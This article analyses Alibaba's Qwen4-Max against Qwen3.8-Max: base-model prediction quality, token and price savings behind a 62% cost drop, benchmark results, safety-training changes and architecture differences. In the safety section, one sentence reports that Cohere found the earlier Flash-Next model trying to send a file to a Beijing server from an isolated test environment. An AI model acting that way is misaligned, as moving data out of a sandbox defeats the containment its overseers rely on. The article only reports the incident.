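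The best evidence about the architecture comes from the base models, before post-training. *Qwen, 새로운 구조처로 이전보다 토큰과 API 가격을 줄인 2.4T 규모 플래그십 모델* (박, 2026), a detailed account on a Korean developer forum, compares how well the base models of Qwen4-Max and Qwen3.8-Max predicted text in four fields. Qwen4-Max needed 5–13% fewer bits per byte. The largest improvement was in knowledge, from 0.560 to 0.486 bits per byte, where a large lookup table might be expected to help most.

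Reinforcement learning can't explain this result, but better or more data could. Alibaba's chart shows training progress as a percentage, not in tokens, so outsiders can't tell whether the two models trained on similar amounts of data. Alibaba also used its own tests.

Alibaba also says that the prediction error never jumped during pretraining, and attributes this mainly to the architecture and improved training optimisation. In Alibaba's earlier comparison, switching the optimiser from AdamW to Muon removed most such jumps without changing the architecture, so the four branches may be only part of the reason.

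### Where the savings come from

*通义千问 Qwen4-Max 正式上线* (杨, 2026) reports that Qwen4-Max scored 52.69 on Work360, Alibaba's in-house test of professional tasks, and Qwen3.8-Max scored 47.74. For the same performance, Qwen4-Max used 24% fewer tokens at its xhigh reasoning setting and 35% fewer at high. The average cost of a task fell 62%, from $4.43 to $1.67.

Part of that fall comes from lower prices. Alibaba cut the price of input from $2 to $1.50 per million tokens, output from $6 to $4.50, and stored input by 70%. If the token savings applied equally to every kind of token, the two effects can be separated:

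| | Cost per task |
|---|---|
| Qwen3.8-Max | $4.43 |
| With fewer tokens only | $2.88–3.37 |
| With lower prices only | $2.20–2.57 |
| Qwen4-Max, with both | $1.67 |

Lower prices probably account for more than half of the saving. Prices in yuan also support this. TechNode reports that the cost in China fell 58%, from 26.58 to 11.16 yuan. The 62% and 58% figures presumably describe the same runs, so the difference between them must come from the price lists.

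The drop in tokens is more likely to come from training than from the architecture. Sparse attention and fewer active parameters reduce the compute needed per token, but they don't directly reduce the number of steps the model takes. The architecture could still have helped indirectly if it made the base model better, since a better model might make fewer mistakes and so need fewer steps.

The architecture may also have helped Alibaba afford the price cuts. Qwen4-Max's active parameters require about 25% less computation per token, and Alibaba cut its standard prices by 25%, but the match could easily be a coincidence. Alibaba competes with Moonshot, DeepSeek and others on price, and it hasn't published what either model costs to run.

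Despite the savings, Qwen4-Max ranks first on only four of the 16 published benchmarks that 박 counts. Stan reports that it scored 75.7 on DeepSWE, up from 56.6 for Qwen3.8-Max and slightly ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 at 74.2. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, it scored 48.5, well behind Kimi K3.1 at 67.2.

Alibaba also changed the safety training. It says it removed data meant to improve attack skills, kept data for defensive cyber work, and added training against chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks. Stan links these changes to scrutiny of earlier Qwen models. In October, the AI company Cohere reported that Flash-Next had tried to send a file to a Beijing server from an isolated test environment.

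### What survived

| Part | Qwen3.8-Max | Qwen4-Max | Alibaba's reason for the change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer pattern | Three Gated DeltaNet, one precise | The same | – |
| Precise attention | Over all earlier tokens | Over selected blocks | Lower cost on long texts |
| Residual path | One vector | Four gated branches | Better flow between layers, stable training |
| Embeddings | One table at the input | N-gram tables added in layer 2 | More capacity for little computation |
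| Main network | 2.4 trillion parameters | 2.4 trillion | – |
| Multi-token prediction | Yes | Yes | – |
| Weights | Released | Closed | None given |

None of these reasons implies that Qwen3.8-Max retrieved details poorly or trained badly. Flash-Next came out only 23 days after Qwen3.8-Max launched in August, so Alibaba must have been working on the new parts before the launch. Qwen3.8-Max was probably the last and largest use of a design that Alibaba already knew how to train, while the team tested that design's replacement at a smaller size.

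In its launch post for Qwen4-Max, Alibaba doesn't mention releasing the model's weights and promises only smaller open models from the same generation. On 4 December, *Welcome Qwen 4* (merve and Yakefu, 2026) presented on-device Qwen 4 models on Hugging Face's blog. Without Qwen4-Max's weights, researchers can't remove its n-gram tables or widen its attention to see what each contributes. They can still do this with Flash-Next, but at about a twentieth of the size.
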